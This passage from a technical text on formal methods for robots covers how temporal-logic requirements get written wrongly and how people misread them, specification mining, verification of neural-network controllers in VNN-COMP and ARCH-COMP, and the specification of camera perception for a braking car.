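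## Getting the right formula

Designers deliberately change a learner's objective when they add discounting, but they can also change an objective by accident, by writing a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. The verifiers, monitors and learners described so far all take the formula as given, so they can't detect this mistake.

### Two formulas that accept the wrong car

The braking deadline □(detected → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> braking) restricts the car only after a detection. If dirt covers the camera lens, the car never detects anyone, hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s and still satisfies the formula. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, where an "if–then" requirement holds because its trigger never occurs.

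Such a car can have high robustness. Suppose "detected" means that the detector's confidence is at least 0.9. If the detector is blind and its confidence is always 0, the implication has a robustness of at least 0.9 at every moment, so a learner rewarded for robustness could score well by never detecting anyone.

A model checker can test for this by also checking □¬detected. If that formula holds, the trigger never occurs in the model, and the proof of the deadline is worthless. But one run with a detection is enough to pass this test, so it won't expose a car that misses only some pedestrians. A better formula uses the pedestrian's actual distance as the trigger:

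□(gap ≤ 25 m → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> (braking ∨ stopped)).

A verifier can evaluate this because the model contains the true gap. A monitor that relies on the blind camera can't.

The second mistake is to confuse "eventually always" with "always eventually". Suppose that after a fault the car must come to rest and stay there, which is ◇□stopped. The formula □◇stopped only requires the car to be stopped infinitely often, so the three-state controller satisfies it by repeating Cruise, Brake, Halt forever. An engineer can't find this error from test logs, because logs are finite and the two formulas are equivalent on finite traces.

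### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) studied such mistakes after two of them heard a robot planning talk in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that nobody pointed out. In the first round, 90 students in a logic course wrote and answered questions, which revealed likely misunderstandings. Three later rounds tested for these by asking people to translate short formulas into English, translate English into LTL, and judge whether a given trace satisfies a formula.

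| Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". Without its box, □(detected → ◇stopped) becomes detected → ◇stopped, which checks *detected* only at the first step. The braking controller starts in Cruise, where *detected* is false, so it satisfies the shorter formula even if it never stops. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought that "φ until ψ" can hold even if ψ never happens.

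Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. Of the 285 formulas the 57 students wrote, 18 were correct for a reading of the question that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. The researchers' figure for writing formulas is also less certain than the students', because each researcher wrote only two.

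In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can use STL formulas to approve a robot's behaviour. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. For each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

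On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to approve formulas. When a formula allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, and approving such a formula is the most dangerous mistake a safety reviewer can make. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

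The result undermines the common claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but its own authors. A trained engineer might still understand the 2 m requirement, because most participants had no training in formal logic and the task required reasoning about all possible plans, which is harder than reading a formula.

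Later studies found similar problems. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) surveyed three groups who knew LTL about its finite-trace version, and novices about the standard version. They found several mistakes, even among experts. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to improve people's performance at validating robot behaviour, but the task remained difficult. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) have started to apply the catalogue of LTL misconceptions in practice.

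### Requirement templates

Engineers can avoid writing formulas by filling in the blanks of a fixed English sentence. *A Toolchain for Verifying Safety Properties of Hybrid Automata via Pattern Templates*, by Frehse, Kekatos and colleagues, provides seven such sentences. One, called bounded response, reads roughly "After q, whenever p holds, s must hold within T time units". For the braking deadline, q is "true", p is "detected", s is "braking" and T is 0.5 s.

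Each sentence comes with a *monitor automaton*, a small hybrid automaton with a location called "error". For the braking deadline, the monitor waits for a detection, starts a clock and moves to "error" if the clock passes 0.5 s before the car brakes. A tool runs the monitor in parallel with the model of the car. The car meets the deadline exactly when "error" is unreachable, so an ordinary reachability tool can check a requirement that Ahmad and Jeannin's logic excludes.

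The monitors add little computation because the sentences are simple. On a model of an electromechanical brake, SpaceEx took 31.7 s with a monitor and 29.4 s without one. By contrast, Frehse and colleagues estimate that an automaton for the short STL formula □◇<sub>[99,100]</sub>(x < 2) needs 200 clocks. They believe that templates are enough for most requirements in practice, but they don't measure this.

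A template guarantees a correct automaton for the completed sentence, but the engineer can still complete the sentence wrongly. One brake requirement is that the caliper's speed must be below 2 mm/s at contact with the disc. Frehse and colleagues express it with the template for "p never holds", where p means that the speed is at least 2 mm/s. This drops "at contact" and forbids the caliper from moving that fast at any time. The error makes the requirement too strict and could only cause a false alarm, but an omission can just as easily make a requirement too weak. Any run in which q never holds also satisfies the templates vacuously.

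Frehse and colleagues say that non-experts can easily understand the templates, but they did not test this on users. The capture-the-flag experiment gives some reason for doubt. Siu and colleagues showed some of the formulas as indented English text. Participants preferred this to symbols, but it did not make their answers significantly more accurate.

### Translation by language models

A language model can translate free English into LTL or STL, with no fixed sentences to choose from. Its output has to pass two tests. It must be well formed, which a parser can check at once, and it must have the right meaning. Consider two translations of "whenever the car detects a pedestrian, it brakes within half a second":

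- □(detected → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> braking)
- □detected → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> braking

Both formulas are well formed, but the second requires the car to brake within half a second of the start only if it detects a pedestrian at every moment of the run. If the car fails to detect the pedestrian even once, it satisfies the formula without ever braking.

Measuring the second kind of success requires comparing what the formulas mean, because a benchmark that compares text would count ¬◇¬stopped as wrong when the reference answer is the equivalent □stopped. For LTL, a program can search for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, and if there is none, the translation is correct. For full MTL over dense time, no algorithm can do this in every case. The test also needs a reference formula, which an engineer with a new requirement doesn't have.

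Language models appear to be much better at the syntax of formulas than at their meaning. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) cites an evaluation of these models, *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). Roy and Huang suggest using a language model to turn users' remarks into formulas, but in their own experiments they assume the translation is given.

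### Mining formulas from behaviour

*Specification mining* infers a formula from examples of behaviour. In the simplest form, an engineer writes a formula with unknown constants, and a program fits the constants to recorded runs. *Video2STL* (2026), which is about generating STL formulas with a vision-language model, describes mining this way, with expert demonstrations as the data. For example, if the smallest gaps in three recorded braking runs are 2.5, 4 and 7 m, then □(gap ≥ c) holds in all three for any c up to 2.5 m, and the strictest choice is 2.5 m.

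If the form of the formula is unknown too, the program usually needs runs that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It looks for the smallest formula that is true on the acceptable runs and false on the unacceptable ones. Without the preference for small formulas, it could return one that just lists the acceptable runs.

One search method generates every formula in order of size, starting with the smallest. Another uses a *SAT solver*, a program that tries to set variables to true or false so that they satisfy a set of constraints. Some variables specify which operator or predicate goes in each position in the formula, and others specify whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each run. Bordais, Neider and Roy proved in 2023 that learning temporal formulas is *NP-hard*, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

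Recordings can also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) assumes that at most k true-or-false values in each recorded run are wrong. For a run with two steps, two predicates and k = 1, the true run could be any of five, and the formula must give the right verdict on at least one of them. The method may also misclassify a limited share of the runs, up to a quarter in some tests.

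They started from known formulas, generated labelled runs, introduced errors and tried to recover the originals. Their results were closer to the originals than those of an earlier method, but none of the ten learned formulas was equivalent to its original. One original was □¬x₀, "x₀ never happens", and the learner returned ¬x₀, "x₀ is false in the first step". Another described an air conditioner that must be on in the next step whenever the room is hot and occupied:

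□((hot ∧ occupied) → ○on).

In three of four tests the learner returned □(on → occupied), which means the air conditioner runs only when the room is occupied. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the direction of the requirement. An air conditioner that never switches on satisfies the learned formula vacuously.

Roy and Huang's learner asks questions instead of relying on a fixed set of recordings. It works in four steps:

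1. Start with a few labelled runs, and keep every LTLf formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels.
2. Choose one of these formulas as the current hypothesis and another as its rival.
3. Find a run on which they disagree, and ask the user whether that run is acceptable.
4. Remove all formulas that disagree with the answer, and repeat until no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis on any run.

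In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. A simpler candidate formula only requires a delivery at some later step. The learner presents the run "pickup, pickup, deliver" to the user, who rejects it. This eliminates the simpler formula, which allows that run.

With this full procedure, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target every time, for all 36 targets. For the 20 targets with no restriction on possible runs, it needed 16.2 labels on average, including ten at the start. The search grows quickly with the size of the formula. The learner generated about 200 candidates for targets with two symbols, 56,000 for five symbols (the size of □(detected → ◇stopped)) and 3.9 million for seven. With the size limit raised from eight to nine symbols, a single run of the learner generated 31 million candidates, took 70 s and used 3.4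 GB of memory.

These results depend on every answer being correct. The "user" was a program that knew the right formula, and Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with wrong labels to future work. A single wrong label would permanently rule out the right formula. They did test wrong hints, where a hint is a partial requirement that the learner uses to narrow its search. When the hints contradicted the right formula, the learner succeeded in only 58 of 100 runs, so a language model that mistranslated a user's remark could keep the learner from finding that formula.

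Random testing is a poor substitute for the targeted questions. In simulated environments, a quicker version of the learner, which compared only three rival formulas at a time, ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs. Sixty random tests exposed 3 of these errors, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected disagreed with the right ones on at most 0.2 per cent of random runs.

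### Whether a mined formula is a requirement

The main objection to mining is that recorded behaviour shows what a system does, not necessarily what it should do. Suppose every recorded car stops 1.2 m from the pedestrian because its gap sensor is badly calibrated. The strictest formula that fits is □(gap ≥ 1.2 m), and any car with the same fault will pass. Labels reduce the problem because a person decides which runs are acceptable, but unlabelled runs of the existing system include no such judgement.

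A mined formula can be treated as a candidate for someone to review, which works when the error is an obviously wrong number. An engineer who knows that the gap must be at least 2 m will reject 1.2 m immediately, and will have discovered a fault in the sensor. The air conditioner formula is harder to catch because it is a sensible rule, and the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment tended to approve what they were shown.

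Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to choose between several formulas instead of approving one, and showing them example runs alongside each formula. They have not tested either idea, but Roy and Huang's questions come close to the second. For the air conditioner, one run in which the room is hot and occupied but the air conditioner stays off is enough. The mined formula accepts this run and the original rejects it, and a reviewer can recognise the problem without reading either formula. However, Roy and Huang's program will show such a run only if one of its other candidates rejects it, so the search has to include the right formula or one close to it.

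## Learned controllers inside a formal model

To check a formula, a verifier also needs a model of the controller. So far the braking car has followed a fixed rule, slowing at 7.5 m/s² once its brakes take hold. Many robots use a neural network instead of a fixed rule. The network might take the gap and the speed as input ten times a second and output a deceleration. A hybrid automaton can describe this without new features, because a network is a long list of simple calculations. A learned controller therefore makes the model larger without making the language more expressive, but the computation needed for verification still rises steeply.

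### Units as switches

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies an *activation function*. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU unit outputs either its input or zero. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the whole network is a linear function, which a program can check quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

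In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and proved that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. The problem is hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the statement "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 otherwise. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive for anything in between, so a network can also detect inputs that are neither true nor false. If a network adds up these terms for all the statements and inputs, its output can reach 0 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every statement. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

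In theory, this is no harder than LTL model checking, which is PSPACE-complete. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks in isolation, includes 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### Bounds without trying every case

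Most tools start by computing bounds on the output. A network with one input and two units is enough to show how:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1].

*Interval arithmetic* keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each part. The first unit lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The resulting interval, [−1, 2], is three times too wide because it allows the first unit to be 0 while the second is 1, although no x produces both values.

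*Branching* treats the two positions of the second switch separately. For x up to 1, the second unit is 0 and f = x, which lies in [0, 1]. For x above 1, f = x − (x − 1) = 1. The tool has to do this subtraction symbolically, because interval arithmetic would give [0, 2] for x above 1.

*Linear relaxation* avoids the split by enclosing the second unit between two straight lines:

a(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2,

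where a can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line gives f ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, so f is at least 0. The lower line gives f ≤ x − a(x − 1), which is at most 2 − a. With a = 0 this bound is 2, and with a = 1 it is 1, which is exact. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, adjusts slopes like a automatically to get the tightest bound.

In larger networks the errors from the lines add up. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, α,β-CROWN uses *branch and bound*: it splits a few units into their two cases and computes new bounds for each. The worst case is still 2ⁿ branches, but the search can stop splitting a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property.

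### Networks on their own

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. In 2026 it had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94 per cent. The sets vary widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
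|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Tools now verify the ACAS Xu networks much faster than they first did. These 45 networks, with 300 units each, replace the large tables in a version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 s per problem.

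The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, but not for transformers about 1,800 times smaller. The choice of problems partly explains this. Some VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, while the transformer set excludes most problems that a basic method could prove. All 36 solved traffic-sign problems had counterexamples, so no tool proved that a property held.

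The tools have so far been able to handle richer requirements. A new version of the competition's specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear formulas and statements about several networks at once. Four sets with 200 problems exist only in this format, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them, although 120 of the answers were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs.

Some of the verifiers' answers are wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, and eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong results or missing counterexamples. ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, far more than any other tool proved. That set contains hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a mistake, and ACT had ten penalties on other sets, so this result needs independent confirmation. Vibecheck, which finished second, had no penalties in the main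 track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step when it runs the network. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs slightly violated the limits, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as right. Since 2026, inputs must satisfy the limits exactly.

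### Closing the loop

A proof about a network on its own covers a single decision. For ACAS Xu, it can show which advice the network gives in certain situations, but not that the aircraft will miss each other. That depends on many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. To verify the whole loop, a tool repeats these steps for every control period:

1. Take the set of states the system may be in.
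2. Bound the network's outputs for all of those states.
3. Move the set forward by one control period, using the physics and the bounds on the output.
4. Check the requirement, and start again with the new set.

Small errors in step 2 can grow quickly. Suppose a car is up to 1 m left or right of its lane centre, and a network corrects half of the offset in every control period. After ten periods the true offset is at most 1 mm. A tool that stores only intervals records an offset between −1 and 1 m and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m, but not which correction goes with which offset. It must therefore allow for a car 1 m to the right moving another 0.5 m to the right. The computed offset grows by half in each period and reaches 58 m after ten.

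The tool does much better if it records how the output depends on the state. If it computes that the correction is half the offset, give or take 5 cm, the computed offset shrinks towards 10 cm instead of growing.

### Ways to keep state and output together

Verisig, which Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2019, turns the network itself into a hybrid automaton. It handles networks with the *sigmoid* activation function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Let y(t) = σ(tx), where x is fixed and t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then y starts at σ(0) = 0.5, ends at σ(x), and follows the differential equation

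y′ = x · y · (1 − y).

For x = 2, y rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is σ(2). Each layer becomes a location that lasts one unit of artificial time, and the jump to the next location computes the next layer's weighted sums. The car's gap and speed stay constant during this time. A reachability tool such as Flow* can analyze the network and the car as one system. The translation is exact, but each unit in a layer adds at least one continuous variable, and the reachability tool still has to over-approximate. The same method works for tanh, a similar smooth function, but not for ReLU.

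NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses *star sets*. A star set resembles a zonotope, but the weights on its generators can satisfy any linear inequalities instead of lying between −1 and 1. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, NNV can split the star in two without losing precision by adding an inequality to each half. Splitting at n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ stars, so NNV can also keep a single, larger star by enclosing the ReLU's graph between straight lines.

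POLAR (2022) uses Taylor models for both the network and the physics. The network's output is a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, so a curved relationship between state and output carries over from one control period to the next. Taylor models suit smooth activation functions and nonlinear motion, but a polynomial fits the kink in a ReLU badly, which widens the error interval. Star sets fit ReLU networks exactly, but they have flat sides and so lose precision when the motion is nonlinear.

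Current tools mix these methods. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN for the network with Flow*'s Taylor models for the physics.

### Closed-loop results in 2026

The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* covers the first ARCH-COMP category for neural-network controllers, in which Verisig, NNV and a third tool, Sherlock, worked on five problems. By 2026 the category had 12 problems and four tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the results in their own *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which is separate from the one on linear systems. The table shows six of the test cases:

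| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Duration and control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s, 50 steps | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
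| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | not given | 10 s, 500 steps | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |

The cruise control problem most resembles the braking car example. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the network controlling the car behind has to keep a distance of at least 10 m plus however far its car travels in 1.4 s at its current speed. All the tools easily prove that it does. For the quadrotor, which has to climb to a given height and stay there, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six directions.

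The balanced pole is difficult to verify because the network acts every 0.02 s, and the errors can grow with each of its 500 decisions. CORA's proof covers a starting set 40 per cent as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

The docking problem has a small state and linear physics, but it remained unsolved for another year. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

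speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The speed and the distance are both square roots of sums of squares, which makes the requirement nonlinear, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this. The margin is also very small. At the nearest starting position, about 99 m away, the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s. The nonlinear formula can't be the only obstacle, because JuliaReach's developers proved the same requirement in 7 s after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 m/s.

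Some results also depend on simplifications. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously rather than at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, it found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement when it acts every 0.05 s. Both results can be correct because the models differ. In an aircraft problem based on ACAS X, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only one fixed strategy at a time, such as always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. That choice could change the network's later advice, so the strategy may not be the worst overall.

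Progress has mostly been in speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded speedups of up to tenfold. Between 2025 and 2026, the set of solved problems hardly changed, but JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### How far this is from current robots

Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in these problems "fairly simple", with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The docking controller has about 67,600 parameters. *Vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, are far larger. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, and π0, also from 2024, has about 3.3 billion. OpenVLA is roughly 100,000 times the size of the docking controller and 50 times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in Ladner and colleagues' overview.

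Current closed-loop verifiers can't verify a robot policy like OpenVLA, and faster computers alone won't change that. Its transformer architecture is an obstacle in addition to its size, since verifiers in VNN-COMP left many problems unsolved even for small transformers. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of the images the camera would record after every movement.

### When the weights change

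A proof about a network holds for one set of weights, so it no longer applies once engineers retrain the network on new data, even if the new network behaves almost identically. They can avoid redoing the whole proof if the original treats the network and the physics separately.

With a delay of half a second, the car has 17.5 m left when it starts braking at 15 m/s, and it may use 15.5 m of that. A constant deceleration b is enough if 15² / (2b) ≤ 15.5, so b has to be at least 7.26 m/s². The proof then has two parts:

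- If the deceleration is always at least 7.26 m/s² while the car brakes, the gap stays at 2 m or more.
- The network's output is always at least 7.26 m/s² for the gaps and speeds that can occur while the car brakes.

The first part doesn't mention the weights, so it survives any retraining. The second is a problem for an open-loop tool such as α,β-CROWN.

Sometimes even the second part needs no new search. Suppose the old network's output was always at least 7.5 m/s², and its last layer adds up 20 values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight. If retraining changes only these 20 weights, each by at most 0.01, the output changes by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so it is still at least 7.3 and the requirement holds. If the weights change by up to 0.02, the output could fall to 7.1, and the verifier has to run again.

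After an update to a network, the verifier can reuse its earlier work. IVAN, which Shubham Ugare and colleagues presented in 2023, starts from the case splits that were useful for the old network. After small updates, it was on average 3.8 times as fast as verification from scratch for ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. The benefit probably shrinks after a long retraining, because the verifier then needs to split different units.

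### Training a network so that it can be verified

Training can also make a controller easier to verify. The two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, while CROWN-Reach verified it only about six times as fast. These results come from a single pair of networks.

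Such training can reduce ordinary performance. One image classifier in VNN-COMP, trained for provable robustness to small changes, correctly classified 84 per cent of unchanged images. The same architecture classified only 57 per cent correctly when trained for robustness to changes four times as large.

Engineers can also train a *neural certificate*, which is a barrier or Lyapunov function represented by a neural network. Training adjusts the certificate, and often the controller too, until the certificate's conditions hold on sampled states. A verifier then searches all states for violations, and any it finds become training data for the next round. If the verifier proves that no violation exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how it was trained.

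A learned certificate can be much larger than one written by hand. The braking car's barrier certificate contained the term v²/15, which a ReLU network can only approximate with straight pieces. Since the certificate must fall during braking, the slope of each piece must exceed v/7.5 for every speed v it covers. With k equal pieces between 0 and 15 m/s, the approximation therefore exceeds 15 × (k + 1)/k at full speed. The spare half metre allows at most 15.5, so the network needs more than 30 pieces to replace one quadratic term.

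Cersyve is one of two VNN-COMP benchmark sets that test neural certificates. It combines the certificate, the controller and the system's motion in a single network, and the verifier has to cover the whole state space, which has two to six variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The set includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning repaired them, but the published totals don't separate the two versions.

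The second set concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs, while no other tool solved more than nine. However, the problems model the quadrotor with a small network trained to approximate its equations, so the proofs apply to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

### Verifying the policy or the process that learns it

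Manganaris and colleagues divide research on formal methods for robot learning into work that uses specifications to guide training and work that verifies the resulting policy. Training with a formal specification doesn't prove that the policy satisfies it, so the policy still has to be verified. A reward machine, for example, can encode the braking deadline exactly, but training may still produce a policy that misses the deadline in one run out of a thousand.

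Verifying the learning process is more ambitious, because the proof would have to cover every network that training could produce, whatever the data and the random starting weights. The PAC guarantees for reinforcement learning are results of this kind, but they allow a small probability of failure and are available only for finitary LTL objectives. A robot that keeps learning after deployment needs either a guarantee about the process or a new proof after every update. CORA took 33 s on the quadrotor, which would be too slow for a controller that changes every second.

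A simple way to get a guarantee that survives learning is to restrict what the network can do. Engineers can pass its output through a fixed final step while the car brakes for a pedestrian:

deceleration = max(7.26, network output).

The car now brakes hard enough on a dry road whatever the network's weights, so a single proof covers all future training, but the car can no longer learn to brake gently when it has plenty of room. A *shield* overrides an action only when that action could lead to a violation. This is less restrictive, but it requires a model to predict the consequences of each action. Neither method helps if the car never starts to brake because its camera has missed the pedestrian.

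## Perception: specifying what a camera should see

The networks in the closed-loop competition receive numbers such as a gap and a speed, but a camera supplies pixels. A perception component has to turn those pixels into the predicate "there is a pedestrian within 25 m" before a formula about braking can use it. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> possible images. Some of them show a pedestrian within 25 m, but nobody knows how to write a formula that picks those out. It would have to cover people who are sitting down, carrying umbrellas or half hidden by a parked car. Replacing the neural network with a hand-written detector wouldn't help, because its designers wouldn't have such a formula either.

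### True, reported, and reported in time

The braking example has mostly treated three claims as one: that a pedestrian is within 25 m, that the detector reports this, and that it does so early enough. If the detector misses a single frame, the first claim becomes true before the second. The camera takes ten frames a second, so the report arrives 0.1 s late, when the gap is 23.5 m, and the car stops 1 m from the pedestrian. The table assumes that the detector keeps reporting the pedestrian once it has found them.

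| Requirement | Report at 25 m | Report 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|
| □(gap ≤ 25 m → ◇detected) | true | true |
| □(gap ≤ 25 m → ◇<sub>[0,0.03]</sub> detected) | true | false |
| □(detected → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> (braking ∨ stopped)) | true | true |
| □(gap ≥ 2 m) | true | false |

In the late run, the detector finds the pedestrian and the brakes meet their own deadline, but the car still violates the 2 m requirement. The car covers its half-metre margin in 0.033 s, and even a one-frame delay is three times that long.

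A vehicle may detect an object promptly and still be unable to predict its path. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022), several sensors had detected her, but the vehicle could not predict her path because the perception system did not classify her consistently.

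### Stable answers near a given image

One kind of specification avoids defining a pedestrian by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. If x is that image and N(x) is the network's label for it, the requirement is

‖x′ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε → N(x′) = N(x).

The left side means that no pixel value in x′ differs from its value in x by more than ε. This is a precise formula over pixels, and tools such as α,β-CROWN can check it, although they found only counterexamples for the competition's traffic signs. It also addresses a real weakness of learned classifiers, which, as Seshia and colleagues point out, can give the wrong label after changes too small for a person to notice.

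But a network that labels every image "empty road" satisfies the formula. If the network is wrong about x, the formula requires it to be wrong about all the neighbouring images too. And because the formula covers single images, it doesn't specify how soon a report must come.

The neighbourhood also poorly represents how images change on a road. Dimming a scene by a fifth changes a pixel value of 200 to 160, far outside a neighbourhood with an ε of 2, though a driver would still see the pedestrian. Jeannette Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, therefore considers it more interesting to prove robustness to meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening the image. An engineer can write darkening as x′ = b·x, with b between 0.6 and 1, so the verifier has to consider only one varying number instead of 1.8 million.

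However, someone has to think of each such change. Graffiti on a stop sign has fooled a classifier, and a specification that covers only changes in brightness would miss it. The right set of changes also depends on the task. In Wing's example, a classifier used on the road should still recognise a dented car as a car, but one that inspects new cars at the factory should react to the dent.

### Requirements on the whole car

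Seshia and colleagues propose that designers specify what the whole vehicle must do and leave the detector unspecified. They expect this to be easier in most cases than specifying the detector itself. For example, □(gap ≥ 2 m) requires the gap to always be at least 2 m, and can be written without reference to images or learned components.

The requirement on the car also determines which detector errors matter. At a speed of v m/s, the car needs a report while the gap is still at least

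0.5v + v²/15 + 2 metres.

This is 24.5 m at 15 m/s but 13.7 m at 10 m/s. Missing someone 20 m away is therefore dangerous at the higher speed but harmless at the lower speed if the detector finds them soon afterwards. An ordinary accuracy score counts both errors equally.

If a simulated run violates the requirement, an engineer still has to find out which component was responsible. Seshia and colleagues suggest using existing methods from formal verification for explaining counterexamples, including counterfactual reasoning. In the braking example, this means rerunning the scene with a perfect detector. If the car then stops in time, the detector was at fault.

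The approach works well for simulation, where the true gap is available to the program. For a proof, the environment model E must also describe which images the camera could take of every possible street, in every light, because the detector is still part of the car and takes images as input. Φ no longer defines a pedestrian, but the builders of E have to decide what pedestrians can look like. If they include only people in bright clothes, the proof covers only those people. Seshia and colleagues accept that testers will still want some specification of the detector itself, and suggest mining an approximate one from its behaviour.

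### Formulas about objects and boxes

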